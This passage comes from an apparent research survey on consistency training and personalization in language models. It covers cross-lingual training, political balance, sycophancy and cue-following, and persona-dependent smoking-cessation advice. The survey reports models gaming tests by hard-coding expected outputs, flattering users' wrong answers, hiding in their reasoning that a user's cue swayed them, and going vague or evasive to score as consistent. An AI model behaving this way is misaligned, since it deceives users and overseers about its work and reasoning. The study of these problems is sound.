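| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

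Consistency and accuracy usually improved together, but in mathematics Llama became more consistent and less accurate, while Mistral did the reverse. Llama's gains in consistency are probably overstated, because Choi kept only questions on which Llama 3.1 8B had done well with some wordings and worse with others. Almost any change to that model would make it look more consistent on those questions.

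Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, trained models to give the same answers in different languages. Their method, direct consistency optimization, combines the probabilities that the original model gives an answer $y$ in the two languages:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x) \times p_{\text{other}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the answer's probability when the question is in the asker's language, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is its probability when the question is translated into the other language. The strength $\beta$ sets how much the other language counts. The training needs translated questions and candidate answers, but nobody has to mark which answers are right.

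Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra 80% of the time and Sydney 20% in English, but Canberra 30% and Sydney 70% in Swahili. With $\beta = 1$, Canberra scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and Sydney 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the trained model answers Canberra 63% of the time in both languages. Canberra scores higher because the model favored it more strongly in English than it favored Sydney in Swahili. If the model had answered Sydney 95% of the time in Swahili, the scores would be 0.04 and 0.19, and the trained model would answer Sydney 83% of the time in both languages. English speakers would then get the correct answer 17% of the time instead of 80%, and comparing the two languages would no longer reveal the error.

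In practice, confidence was usually a good guide. Liu and colleagues trained nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them in 26 languages. They used a translated version of MMLU to score how similarly each model ranked the possible answers in different languages, on a scale up to 100. Training raised Qwen2.5 14B's score from 68.6 to 79.2, and its accuracy from 72.5% to 76.5% in English and from 58.1% to 67.7% in the other languages. Qwen3 14B was already more consistent, and its score rose by only 2.7 points. Its accuracy rose by about 1 point or less in English and slightly more in the other languages.

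The result depends on which language the training protects. In an English–Swahili experiment in Liu and colleagues' conference slides, the most consistent version of the model was also the worst for English speakers.

| Setting | Consistency | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the English answers | 56.6 | +3.3 points | +4.2 points |
| Treat both alike | 59.2 | −4.8 points | +2.3 points |
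| Protect the Swahili answers | 59.5 | −11.7 points | +0.2 points |

A developer who chose the most consistent setting would have lowered accuracy for English speakers by almost 12 points. Someone has to know which language has the better answers, which requires an answer key for at least some questions.

On political topics, training can aim for equal treatment of opposing sides rather than identical answers. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) pair topics such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, then ask a model to argue for or against each. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticize two religions, it wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and offered something narrower. As with the MSG replies, a reader can see the double standard only by comparing the two responses.

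The researchers score two properties. "Sentiment consistency" is high when a judge model rates the paired replies as similar in framing, caveats and skepticism. "Helpfulness consistency" is an average of how fully each reply does what the user asked. After training on about 500 prompts for each property, Qwen3 14B rose from 20.9% to 61.5% on sentiment consistency and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness consistency. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3%. On a test that other researchers designed, Qwen's score for treating opposing requests alike rose from 82% to 98%.

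Another model writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning reply, and the training defines balance as the midpoint between them. Phan and colleagues warn that if those two replies are lopsided, the trained model will be too. A falsehood in both replies could also remain after training, since it favors neither side. Readers would get the same false claim without the difference in tone that might have made them suspicious.

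### When the copied answer is wrong

With any of these methods, training can make the model give a wrong answer to people who used to get the right one, as in the Sydney example. In BCT, this happens whenever the model's answer to the clean prompt is false.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, counted such cases in their training data for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The cue named the correct answer in 239 of 1,213 training questions. Gemma's clean answer was wrong on 144 of those 239 questions (60%), and Llama's was wrong on 114 (48%). On these questions, BCT trained the model to reject a correct suggestion and repeat its own mistake.

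After training, the models resisted correct cues about as much as wrong ones. The researchers took questions that a model got wrong without a cue and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the model gave the suggested answer more than half the time in both cases. Four kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT, all greatly reduced the effect of both cues, and the two reductions differed by no more than 7 percentage points.

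Consistency training makes a model less useful to people who know the answer, but it also shows them more of the model's errors, because a sycophantic model hides its errors from experts by agreeing with them. Suppose the model is wrong about MSG, and 100 nutritionists who know better mention their view when they ask. If the model goes along with them 60% of the time, only 40 of them see the false answer. If training cuts that to 20%, 80 see it.

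The effect is worse for an ordinary asker who happens to be right, because the model now contradicts a true belief, and someone without expertise may give it up. A user who notices an error and says so may also have more trouble getting the model to correct it. Gupta and colleagues tested only suggestions without evidence, but they cite other work in which suppressing sycophancy made models worse at changing an answer for good reasons.

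They also tried to make BCT selective by using an answer key. This version kept a recorded answer if it was right, replaced a wrong one if the cue was right, and dropped the remaining questions. It left the model more responsive to correct cues than ordinary BCT did, but also more responsive to wrong ones. Using an answer key to choose the training data was not enough to teach these models to tell correct cues from wrong ones.

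### Flaws that become stronger

A model can also have a bad habit that shows up in many of its answers, and consistency training may reinforce it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on 108 models that they had deliberately given one of four flaws:

- **Reward hacking:** the model games a test, for example by writing a program that contains the expected outputs instead of solving the problem.
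- **Emergent misalignment:** after training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, the model behaves badly in other areas too.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model relies on an accidental pattern, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating.
- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

In five of the methods, the model writes its own new training answers, often by choosing among several drafts or revising one. The other two methods are BCT and ACT. For each flaw, the table shows how much BCT and ACT changed its rate, in percentage points, and how often it became rarer across all seven methods.

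| Flaw | ACT | BCT | Runs in which the flaw became rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 | 72% |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | −13.2 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 | 25% |

Africa and Mani's first hypothesis was that choosing the best-scoring draft spreads a flaw if flawed drafts tend to score higher than good ones. For example, if 40% of drafts are flawed and they always score higher, the best of three drafts will be flawed 78% of the time ($1 - 0.6^3$). But in most of their tests the score had little to do with the flaw, and training on a single draft reduced reward hacking about as well as choosing among many.

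Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the whole set of training answers. A model's own answers differ from the examples that gave it the flaw, so training on them can gradually remove the flaw. This works best when the flaw is brittle, meaning that it takes many forms and doesn't show up reliably. Reward hacking seems to be brittle in this way. When Africa and Mani compared the training answers that a small and a large model produced for the same prompts, the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, and training that rewards agreement between answers can change little when the answers already agree.

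A control experiment supports part of this account. Training models on one of their own answers per prompt, without selection or revision, cut reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7). Choosing the model's most confident draft raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise a draft raised it by 7.8. So selection and revision seem to affect sycophancy, though they explain little of the other effects.

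They cannot explain why sycophancy rose under BCT and ACT, which involve neither. Africa and Mani suggest that their flawed models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, and that the training therefore copied the flaw. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models whose clean answers were usually sound. But the one clean prompt that Africa and Mani print for this flaw asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which gives the model no opinion to agree with. They leave the full causal explanation open.

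The effect was also much weaker in models like the ones people use. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models trained only to predict text, but barely changed (−0.2) in versions also trained to follow instructions and satisfy users. The risk is greatest when a developer applies consistency training early or starts from a model that is already sycophantic. Testers who compare answers would then see the erratic flaws disappear while sycophancy grew, and sycophancy is the steady kind of flaw that such comparisons are worst at catching.

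### Influence that no longer shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning mentions that the user seems to prefer B, this warns readers that the answer may depend on who asked. BCT can remove this warning. The clean answer never mentions a cue, because its prompt had none, so a model trained to copy it also learns not to mention cues.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. They looked only at questions where the model switched to the suggested wrong answer when they added the cue. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often on these questions, even with kinds of cue they had not seen in training.

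Their alternative, *rate matching*, compares how often the model chooses the suggested option and ignores everything else it writes. For each question, they sample 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. Let $p$ be the share that choose the suggested option with the cue, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share without it. Each response to the prompt with the cue earns a reward of

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

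where $T$ is 1 if the response chose the suggested option and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the model chooses that option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that chooses it earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response earns +0.35 × 0.4 = +0.14. The model learns to choose the option less often until the two rates match, at which point the reward is zero. It can say whatever it likes about the cue along the way.

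BCT reduced wrong switches more than rate matching did on the kind of cue used in training. On five other kinds of cue, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but rate matching did better on GPT-OSS, where BCT made no significant improvement on average. Rate matching didn't significantly reduce mentions of any of those five kinds of cue in either model, although it did reduce mentions of the trained kind significantly in GPT-OSS.

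Chance could account for some of the drop in how often the model mentions the cue after BCT. The researchers compared one response with the cue to one without, so some of the switches they counted happened by chance. A model wouldn't be expected to mention a cue that had no effect on its answer. As training weakens the cue, chance switches make up more of the remaining cases, so the rate of mentions falls even if the model doesn't conceal the cue's influence. But rate matching weakened the new kinds of cue at least as much without the same drop, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

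Hidden influence makes an error harder to confirm as well as to notice. If a checker can see in the reasoning that a user's remark influenced the answer, they know to include the remark when trying to reproduce the error. Without that clue, they may leave the remark out and get the right answer. Rate matching preserves the clue. It worked with 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but needed 16,384 sampled responses to them.

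### Fixes that work in one place

A model trained to ignore a cue in one part of the prompt may still follow it elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues trained models with every cue placed before the question, then tested them with cues in other positions. BCT, ACT and a related method that matches attention (how strongly the model draws on each part of the prompt) usually worked well for cues before the answer options and much less well for cues after them. When the cue came at the very end, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its effect. Differences in cue strength did not explain this pattern. Among cues that had been about equally strong before training, ACT removed 82% of the effect on Llama when they came before the options and 17% when they came after.

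Users put their opinions anywhere in a prompt. A tester who tried only "I think it's B" at the start could report that the problem was solved, while people who added it at the end kept getting the false answer. Google's removal of health summaries for particular search phrases had the same weakness. Placing cues in four positions during BCT made it work for cues at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start.

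Before training, a small group of components inside the models carried the cue's influence to the answer. The researchers reset these components in the trained models to the values they had for the prompt without the cue, and this corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that the cue had caused. Resetting random components corrected at most 12%. The training had weakened the cue's route to the answer without removing it, so a kind of cue that the training didn't cover may still affect the answer.

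Rate matching depended less on position in Llama. The same seemed true in Gemma, but Gemma had developed a preference for option D, which it chose on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that answers D regardless of the cue will appear unaffected by suggestions of A, B or C.

### Answers too vague to conflict

Choosing D every time is a crude way to be consistent. A chatbot that writes freely could do it more subtly by avoiding definite claims. If it told everyone who asked about MSG that opinions differ and that a doctor can advise them, its replies would not contradict each other.

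The scoring rule of Pres and colleagues, which gives −1 to an inconsistent pair of answers and 0 to any other, cannot tell such a model from a good one if it checks only for contradictions:

| Model's answers to a yes-or-no question | Average consistency score |
|---|---|
| Always right | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0 |
| Always vague | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time, at random | −0.32 |

Training on this score alone would push the last model toward any of the other three. Becoming vague may be the easiest change, because the model doesn't have to settle on an answer. People would then find fewer false statements, but only because the model had stopped making statements they could check.

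Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training can have such degenerate solutions, and propose two ways to prevent them. One is to reward helpful and specific answers at the same time. The other is to apply consistency training last, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This penalty would apply to vague answers if the original model gave definite ones. Liu and colleagues' method includes a penalty of this kind by keeping the original model's probabilities in its formula.

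The political experiments provide evidence for the first remedy. When Phan and colleagues trained only for balanced framing, the model learned to hedge, refuse and present both sides without answering. They therefore multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness. For example, if a perfectly balanced but evasive reply scores 1 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, its total reward is only 0.1, whereas adding the scores would give 1.1 and still reward evasion. They also tried a system prompt that Anthropic had published to make Claude more even-handed. The prompt made the framing more balanced but reduced helpfulness at about the same rate.

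Rewarding a model for being specific does not ensure that its claims are true. A model that told every asker that MSG damages the liver could score well for both consistency and specificity. But this false claim would be easier to catch than a vague reply, because a reader who knew better would have a definite claim to dispute.

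## Whether consistent facts leave room for personalization

A model can make the same definite claims to everyone and still explain them differently to a teenager and a pharmacist. Some researchers therefore see no real conflict between consistency and personalization, since tone, vocabulary and examples can adapt to the asker while the facts stay fixed. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Same Question, Different Answers: Auditing Persona-Dependent Variation in Six LLMs on Smoking-Cessation Advice*. (Faghih and colleagues' study of paraphrases has the same main title.)

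The objection is that an answer has room for only some of the relevant facts, so choosing which ones to mention is already a way of adapting the answer to the asker. A pregnant smoker needs to hear which drugs to avoid, and a retired postal worker does not. If the choice of facts depends on the asker, nobody can fully separate an answer's content from its presentation.

Under both positions, a chatbot should not contradict itself by telling one person that MSG is safe and another that it is a poison. The positions differ on omissions, and on who decides when leaving something out is helpful and when it is a fault.

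### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the company reorganized the document in October 2026. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". A model could meet that standard and still tell two people different true things.

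In its February 2025 guidelines, OpenAI addressed consistency more directly. It asked ChatGPT to "give the same factual answer regardless of how a question is phrased" and to politely correct false statements in questions, according to an article on the site techyes. OpenAI clarified its guidance on false premises again in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the October version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI probably still aims for consistency.

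The October version also adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand a user's intent and preferences. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. This is close to the fixed-facts position, because a user's history can show what they want but not whether a drug works.

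Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. An outside tester can directly check a rule about giving the same factual answer by paraphrasing questions, but would have to watch a model in many situations to judge its character.

Written rules don't guarantee behavior in either case. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released although its own Spec discouraged sycophancy. The company traced the problem partly to a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. It said the same about the new version a year later, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

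### Who hears about the medication

Smoking is a good test of the two positions because official guidance already sets out which treatments work for adults. Yousefi and colleagues wrote 12 personas, aged 16, 21, 40 or 68, who described themselves as novice, informed or expert. They included a 40-year-old office manager who had smoked a pack a day for 15 years and a 40-year-old pulmonologist who smoked in secret.

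Each persona asked how to quit smoking, how to quit with gummies, how to quit with a necklace, and how to quit while pregnant. The researchers put every question to six models five times, with and without a special system prompt, for 2,880 responses in all. A program then searched each response for seven kinds of fact:

- nicotine replacement, such as patches and gum
- prescription drugs
- behavioral therapy
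- withdrawal symptoms
- health risks
- telephone quit lines
- stopping abruptly ("cold turkey")

Without the special prompt, every model named prescription drugs least often to the teenagers. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its responses to teenagers and 88% of its responses to the 40-year-olds. Across the six models, the rate for teenagers was 32 to 67 percentage points below each model's highest rate for any adult age group, and 22 to 64 points below the average for the three adult groups.

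More surprisingly, five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet gave novices an average of 4.17 of the seven facts and experts 2.74. When the pulmonologist asked how to quit, one of Claude Sonnet's answers focused on the shame that healthcare workers feel about smoking and included only two of the seven facts. The exception, GPT-5.5, gave experts slightly more facts than novices.

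The models may leave out the basics on the assumption that an expert already knows them. Yousefi and colleagues point out that this assumption can be wrong, because a pulmonologist may know that a drug exists without ever having considered taking it. Leaving out the basics could also make errors harder to find. If Claude Sonnet had one of these facts wrong, an expert would be about a third less likely than a novice to be shown the error, assuming that each fact was equally likely to be the wrong one. In the earlier formula, the covariance between seeing an error and being able to recognize it would be negative.

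The personas differ in too many ways to show that age or expertise caused these gaps. The 16-year-old novice had recently moved from vaping to cigarettes, while the 68-year-olds had smoked for much longer. A doctor might discuss medication sooner with a heavy smoker, whatever the patient's age. GPT-5.5 named the drugs less often to the 21-year-old novice, who had started smoking at parties, than to the 40- and 68-year-olds, which could reflect age, smoking history or both. The pulmonologist and the office manager differ in occupation and smoking history as well as knowledge. To separate these causes, researchers would have to keep smoking history the same and change one trait at a time.

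### A floor under the facts

The special system prompt required answers to include certain facts, such as the generic and brand names of the prescription drugs. It also prohibited the model from omitting drug names because someone seemed young, sending people to an authority figure instead of answering, or shortening answers for users who seemed young or inexpert. Tone, vocabulary and examples could still vary. The one exception was pregnancy, where the model was told not to recommend nicotine replacement or prescription drugs.

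The table shows each measure before and after the researchers added the prompt. The two columns on drugs cover all four questions, but the fact count leaves out the pregnancy question.

| Model | Teenagers' answers that named the drugs | Adults' answers that named the drugs (range over three age groups) | Facts out of seven | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 57% → 100% | 70–88% → 93–100% | 4.1 → 4.7 | 194 → 248 |
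| Claude Sonnet | 50% → 97% | 97–98% → 95–97% | 3.7 → 5.1 | 199 → 350 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% → 93% | 78–90% → 93–95% | 5.0 → 5.1 | 1,117 → 456 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% → 87% | 37–75% → 83–93% | 4.4 → 5.8 | 1,123 → 597 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% → 83% | 83–88% → 78–83% | 4.9 → 6.1 | 453 → 347 |
| Grok 4.3 | 55% → 75% | 98–100% → 75–85% | 6.1 → 5.5 | 622 → 296 |

The age groups ended within 10 points of each other in every model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also fitted more facts into fewer words, which weakens the argument that an answer has no room for everything. Claude Sonnet, though, needed about 150 extra words.

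The pregnancy question, which makes up a quarter of the responses, is the main reason Grok seems to have achieved equality by telling adults less. With the prompt, Grok named prescription drugs in only 12% of its answers to that question. To reach its overall rate of 78%, it must have named them in almost every answer to the other three (0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 12% = 78%).

Grok's lower fact count is also partly intended. Its mentions of quitting cold turkey fell from 56% to 4%, in line with the prompt's ban on methods without good evidence. But its mentions of health risks also fell, from 83% to 63%, although the prompt included a request for them. Yousefi and colleagues attribute this second drop to the prompt making Grok's answers too short.

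The prompt also made models less likely to refer people to a doctor or another authority. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of answers with such a referral fell from 50% to 5%. This is an improvement if the lost referrals had been given in place of an answer. But the program detected referrals by searching for phrases such as "talk to your doctor", which also belong in a good answer about prescription drugs. Nobody checked the program's scores against human readers' judgments, so some of the lost referrals may have been useful.

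An outdated fact in the floor would reach everyone, like any other uniform error, but the operator could correct it by editing one text.

### When the teenager should get a different answer

Giving teenagers the same advice as adults may be medically wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved these prescription drugs for adolescents who want to quit smoking. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an official panel of experts, recommends medication for adults but not for adolescents. Age is therefore relevant to what the model should recommend, because changing the asker's age alone would change the correct answer.

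The panel concluded that there was too little evidence to weigh the drugs' benefits against their harms in teenagers, not that the drugs were harmful. Yousefi and colleagues also cite a more recent trial in which one of the drugs, varenicline, helped people aged 16 to 25 stop vaping and caused few problems. A chatbot could tell the 16-year-old about varenicline without recommending it, explain why doctors do not usually start with it at that age, and suggest counseling.

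The audit's scoring could not distinguish that answer from one that told a teenager to take the drug, because both name it. On the pregnancy question, for example, five of the six models still named the drugs when given the prompt, but mostly to warn against them. In the answers the researchers checked by hand, no model recommended a prescription drug to a pregnant user.

Yousefi and colleagues conclude that a proper floor has to take age into account. This concedes a point to the selection position, because somebody has to decide which facts belong to which group. The fixed-facts position is still defensible in a narrower form, which is that people whose circumstances call for the same guidance should get the same core facts. Some of what the audit found still fails that standard. The guidance on medication does not depend on whether a 40-year-old smoker is a pulmonologist, so a model has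 no medical reason to tell the pulmonologist less.

### Whether knowing the user makes a model less accurate

Personalization could affect which facts a model includes, and it could also make those facts wrong. Sun and colleagues found that it often made them wrong. They gave three open models the record of a user's past chats, or a summary of it, and asked factual questions whose answers did not depend on the user. The models answered only 9% to 40% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the personalization method. A correction that removed the history's influence wherever it looked risky raised the figure to between 58% and 86%.

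Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found almost no such harm. They gave nine models 999 multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy and added "I strongly believe the answer is" followed by a wrong option. This lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points on philosophy and 15 on law. Adding a persona lowered it by about one more point. For eight of the nine models on philosophy and seven on law, the persona did not significantly change how often they agreed with the wrong belief. With the persona, Mistral Small's agreement on law questions fell from 67.8% to 57.2%.

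The two experiments asked different things of their models:

| | Sun and colleagues | Kelley and Riedl |
|---|---|---|
| What the model knew about the user | Past chats or a summary of them | An invented persona of 100 to 150 words |
| How it related to the question | Questions chosen to resemble the chats | Persona picked at random |
| Instruction | Answer from the history or summary | None on how to use the persona |
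| User's wrong belief | Not stated with the question | Stated outright, with and without the persona |
| Models | Three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters | Nine larger and smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Sun and colleagues designed their test to provoke errors. For each user, they chose the factual questions most similar to that user's past conversations, because a model is most likely to mistake a personal detail for the answer when the topics overlap. They then told the model to answer from those conversations, which did not contain the answer, so a model that followed this instruction was unlikely to be right.

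But the instruction can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy fell further when the researchers kept the instruction the same and included more of the user's history.

They also simulated the effect on learners by having small models play students who questioned a larger model and then took a test. Students with a personalized teacher scored 10.5% lower on average. But the researchers had told the ordinary teacher to explain in detail, as if to a beginner, and the personalized one to answer concisely, so some of the difference probably came from the quality of the teaching.

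Kelley and Riedl's design was likely to show little effect. Sycophancy requires some indication of which answer the user favors, and the user had already stated this, so a random persona could add nothing about it. With about 500 questions per subject, their test could easily have missed an increase of less than 9 points in any one model, although the tiny average change in accuracy makes a large general effect unlikely.

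Both results can therefore be right. Unrelated facts about a person seem to reduce the accuracy of recent models only a little, while related memories can reduce it a lot if the model treats them as evidence. A commercial chatbot falls between these cases because it looks up memories that seem related to the question, but its provider need not tell it to base the answer on them. An experiment that gave today's chatbots related memories without that instruction would be more informative than either result.

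### Settling the content first

If knowing the asker can distort an answer, a system could work out the answer before it considers who is asking. This is the idea behind identity-robust generation, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, built in three stages:

1. A program finds statements of identity in the question, such as "I am a high school student". A language model then judges whether removing each one would change the information needed to answer.
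2. The system removes the irrelevant ones and answers the question that remains.
3. If personalization is wanted, the model rewrites this answer to suit the asker. A check compares the two versions and keeps the neutral one if the meaning has changed.

The researchers had first examined the activations of Llama 3.3 70B while it answered questions for 18 identities. A simple classifier could use these activations to tell true answers from false ones with 86% to 87% accuracy for every identity. But the accuracy of the model's answers varied by up to 3.8 points between identities. The asker's identity seems to have affected the model's answers more than its internal representation of what was true.

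To measure the remaining variation, they used the average distance between each identity's score and the mean score:

$$PB = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i - \bar{s}|$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score for identity $i$, and $\bar{s}$ is the mean over all $n$ identities. If the model answered 80%, 78% and 76% of questions correctly for three groups of askers, the measure would be (2 + 0 + 2) / 3, or about 1.3 points. A model that is equally bad for everyone gets zero on this measure, so evaluators have to check accuracy separately.

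The first two stages reduced this measure by 77% on average in tests of factual accuracy, general knowledge, ambiguous questions and safety. Llama's accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of its level when nobody stated an identity. Instructing models to ignore identity was less reliable and increased the variation on the safety test by 32%. However, there was often little variation to remove, since the average distance was already below one point in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

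The method depends on correctly judging which traits matter. People who checked 500 rewritten questions agreed with 98.8% of them. In one of the failures, the system removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. On the smoking questions, it should drop "I'm a pulmonologist" and keep "I'm 16", because without the age the teenager would get the adult's answer. The system thus confines the selection position's difficulty to one early step, which a tester can at least inspect.

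Stage 3 has had only a narrow test. Zhang and colleagues adapted answers to the reading levels of high school students and people with PhDs, and the answers became easier or harder to read without much change in accuracy. They did not test whether the system could choose better examples or a kinder tone. The system also handles only identities that the asker states, so dialect or a stored memory could still affect the answer. Each answer takes several model calls instead of one.

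### Testing with two sets of questions

A model that ignores the user would do well on any test of facts that don't depend on the asker. To measure how much useful personalization a method removes, researchers also need a set of questions whose answers should change with the asker.

Sun and colleagues had split their 1,000 questions this way, and used the two halves to test a correction that works on the model's activations. Let $h'$ be the activations when the model has the user's history, and let $v$ be the change that the history caused. A small classifier estimates the risk that the history is distorting a fact. If the risk is above a chosen threshold, the strict version of the correction subtracts the change:

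$$h_{\text{new}} = h' - v$$

A gentle version instead nudges the activations toward factual answers when the risk is high and toward personal ones when it is low. A mixed version uses the gentle version below the threshold and the strict one above it. The table shows results averaged over the three models when they retrieved parts of the user's past chats.

| Correction | Right on questions that need the history | Right on questions that should not depend on it |
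|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 26.4% |
| Gentle | 36.3% | 35.9% |
| Strict | 30.4% | 80.8% |
| Mixed | 34.8% | 79.9% |

The mixed version lost about 2 points on personal questions and gained more than 50 on factual ones, which removed almost all of the conflict. This may be weaker support for the fixed-facts position than it looks, because the classifier may have learned to recognize the source of a question instead of the risk. The personal questions came from a benchmark of chat histories and the factual ones from two collections of encyclopedia-style questions, so the two sets were easy to tell apart. The method also needs access to a model's activations, so someone who rents a closed model can't use it.

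A harder test would use questions that need both kinds of information, as "How do I quit smoking?" does. Researchers could then sort claims instead of questions:

| Claim | 40-year-old | 16-year-old | Pregnant adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| What withdrawal feels like | Include | Include | Include |
| Behavioral support can help | Include | Include | Include |
| Prescription drugs | Offer as an option | Name, and explain why they are not the usual first choice | Do not recommend, and refer to a healthcare provider |

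The first two rows are the fixed set, which has six entries, and the last row is the changing set, which has three. A model that gave everyone the 40-year-old's answer would score 6 out of 6 on the fixed claims and 1 out of 3 on the changing ones. A model that adapted the advice on drugs correctly but left out the details of withdrawal for the teenager would score 5 out of 6 and 3 out of 3. Averaging the two scores would hide which mistake each model had made.

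Researchers could repeat this test while varying how strongly a model adapts to the user. If the model scored nearly perfectly on both sets at some setting, the facts could be separated from the adaptation in practice. If every gain on one set came with a loss on the other, the selection position would be right for that model and that topic. Someone with medical knowledge would still have to fill in the table.

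### Questions about values

For some questions, nobody can fill in such a table, because several answers may be legitimate. If two people ask whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one, a model might reasonably encourage one person and caution the other.

Kelley and Riedl studied how a persona changes answers to such questions. For each question, a judge model compared a reply written with a persona to one written without it. A score of 50% means the persona made no difference.

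| Reply with the persona was judged | Personal advice | Moral judgments |
|---|---|---|
| More emotionally validating | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| More tentative | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| More accepting of how the user saw the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |

The moral questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault, and the researchers chose cases where the forum had decided they were. When given a persona for the user, the models wrote more sympathetically but assigned about as much blame as they did without one. Supporters of the fixed-facts position want this result, here extended from facts to a moral verdict. On personal advice, the models questioned the user's view of the problem more often when given a persona. Some of that increase may come from how the judge assessed replies, because a reply that brings in the user's personality adds a perspective that the question lacked.

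In debates, by contrast, when a user disagreed with a model's position, the reply with a persona was more open and less confident in 72.6% of comparisons. In longer debates, which the researchers ran on a single model, a persona alone did not make the model change sides significantly more often, but it did so when the user's arguments drew on personal experience. The same kind of pressure led the model to endorse what users wanted at the moment over their stated long-term goals.

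Even when advice may differ between askers, it usually depends on facts that should stay the same. Someone who wants to leave a job and someone who is unsure both need to know how long their savings will last, and a tester can check the model's estimate separately from its recommendation. Stenseke and Kierans propose that a model should also be transparent about its reasons for departing from consistency. If an answer includes the reason "because you told me that security matters most to you", the asker can correct a misunderstanding.

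Personalization is harder to notice when the model has guessed what the user wants. In the debates, models were more open toward personas that another model had rated as preferring validation, even though the personas' descriptions didn't ask for it. A user who received a sympathetic reply would not know that the model would have disagreed more confidently with someone who seemed tougher.
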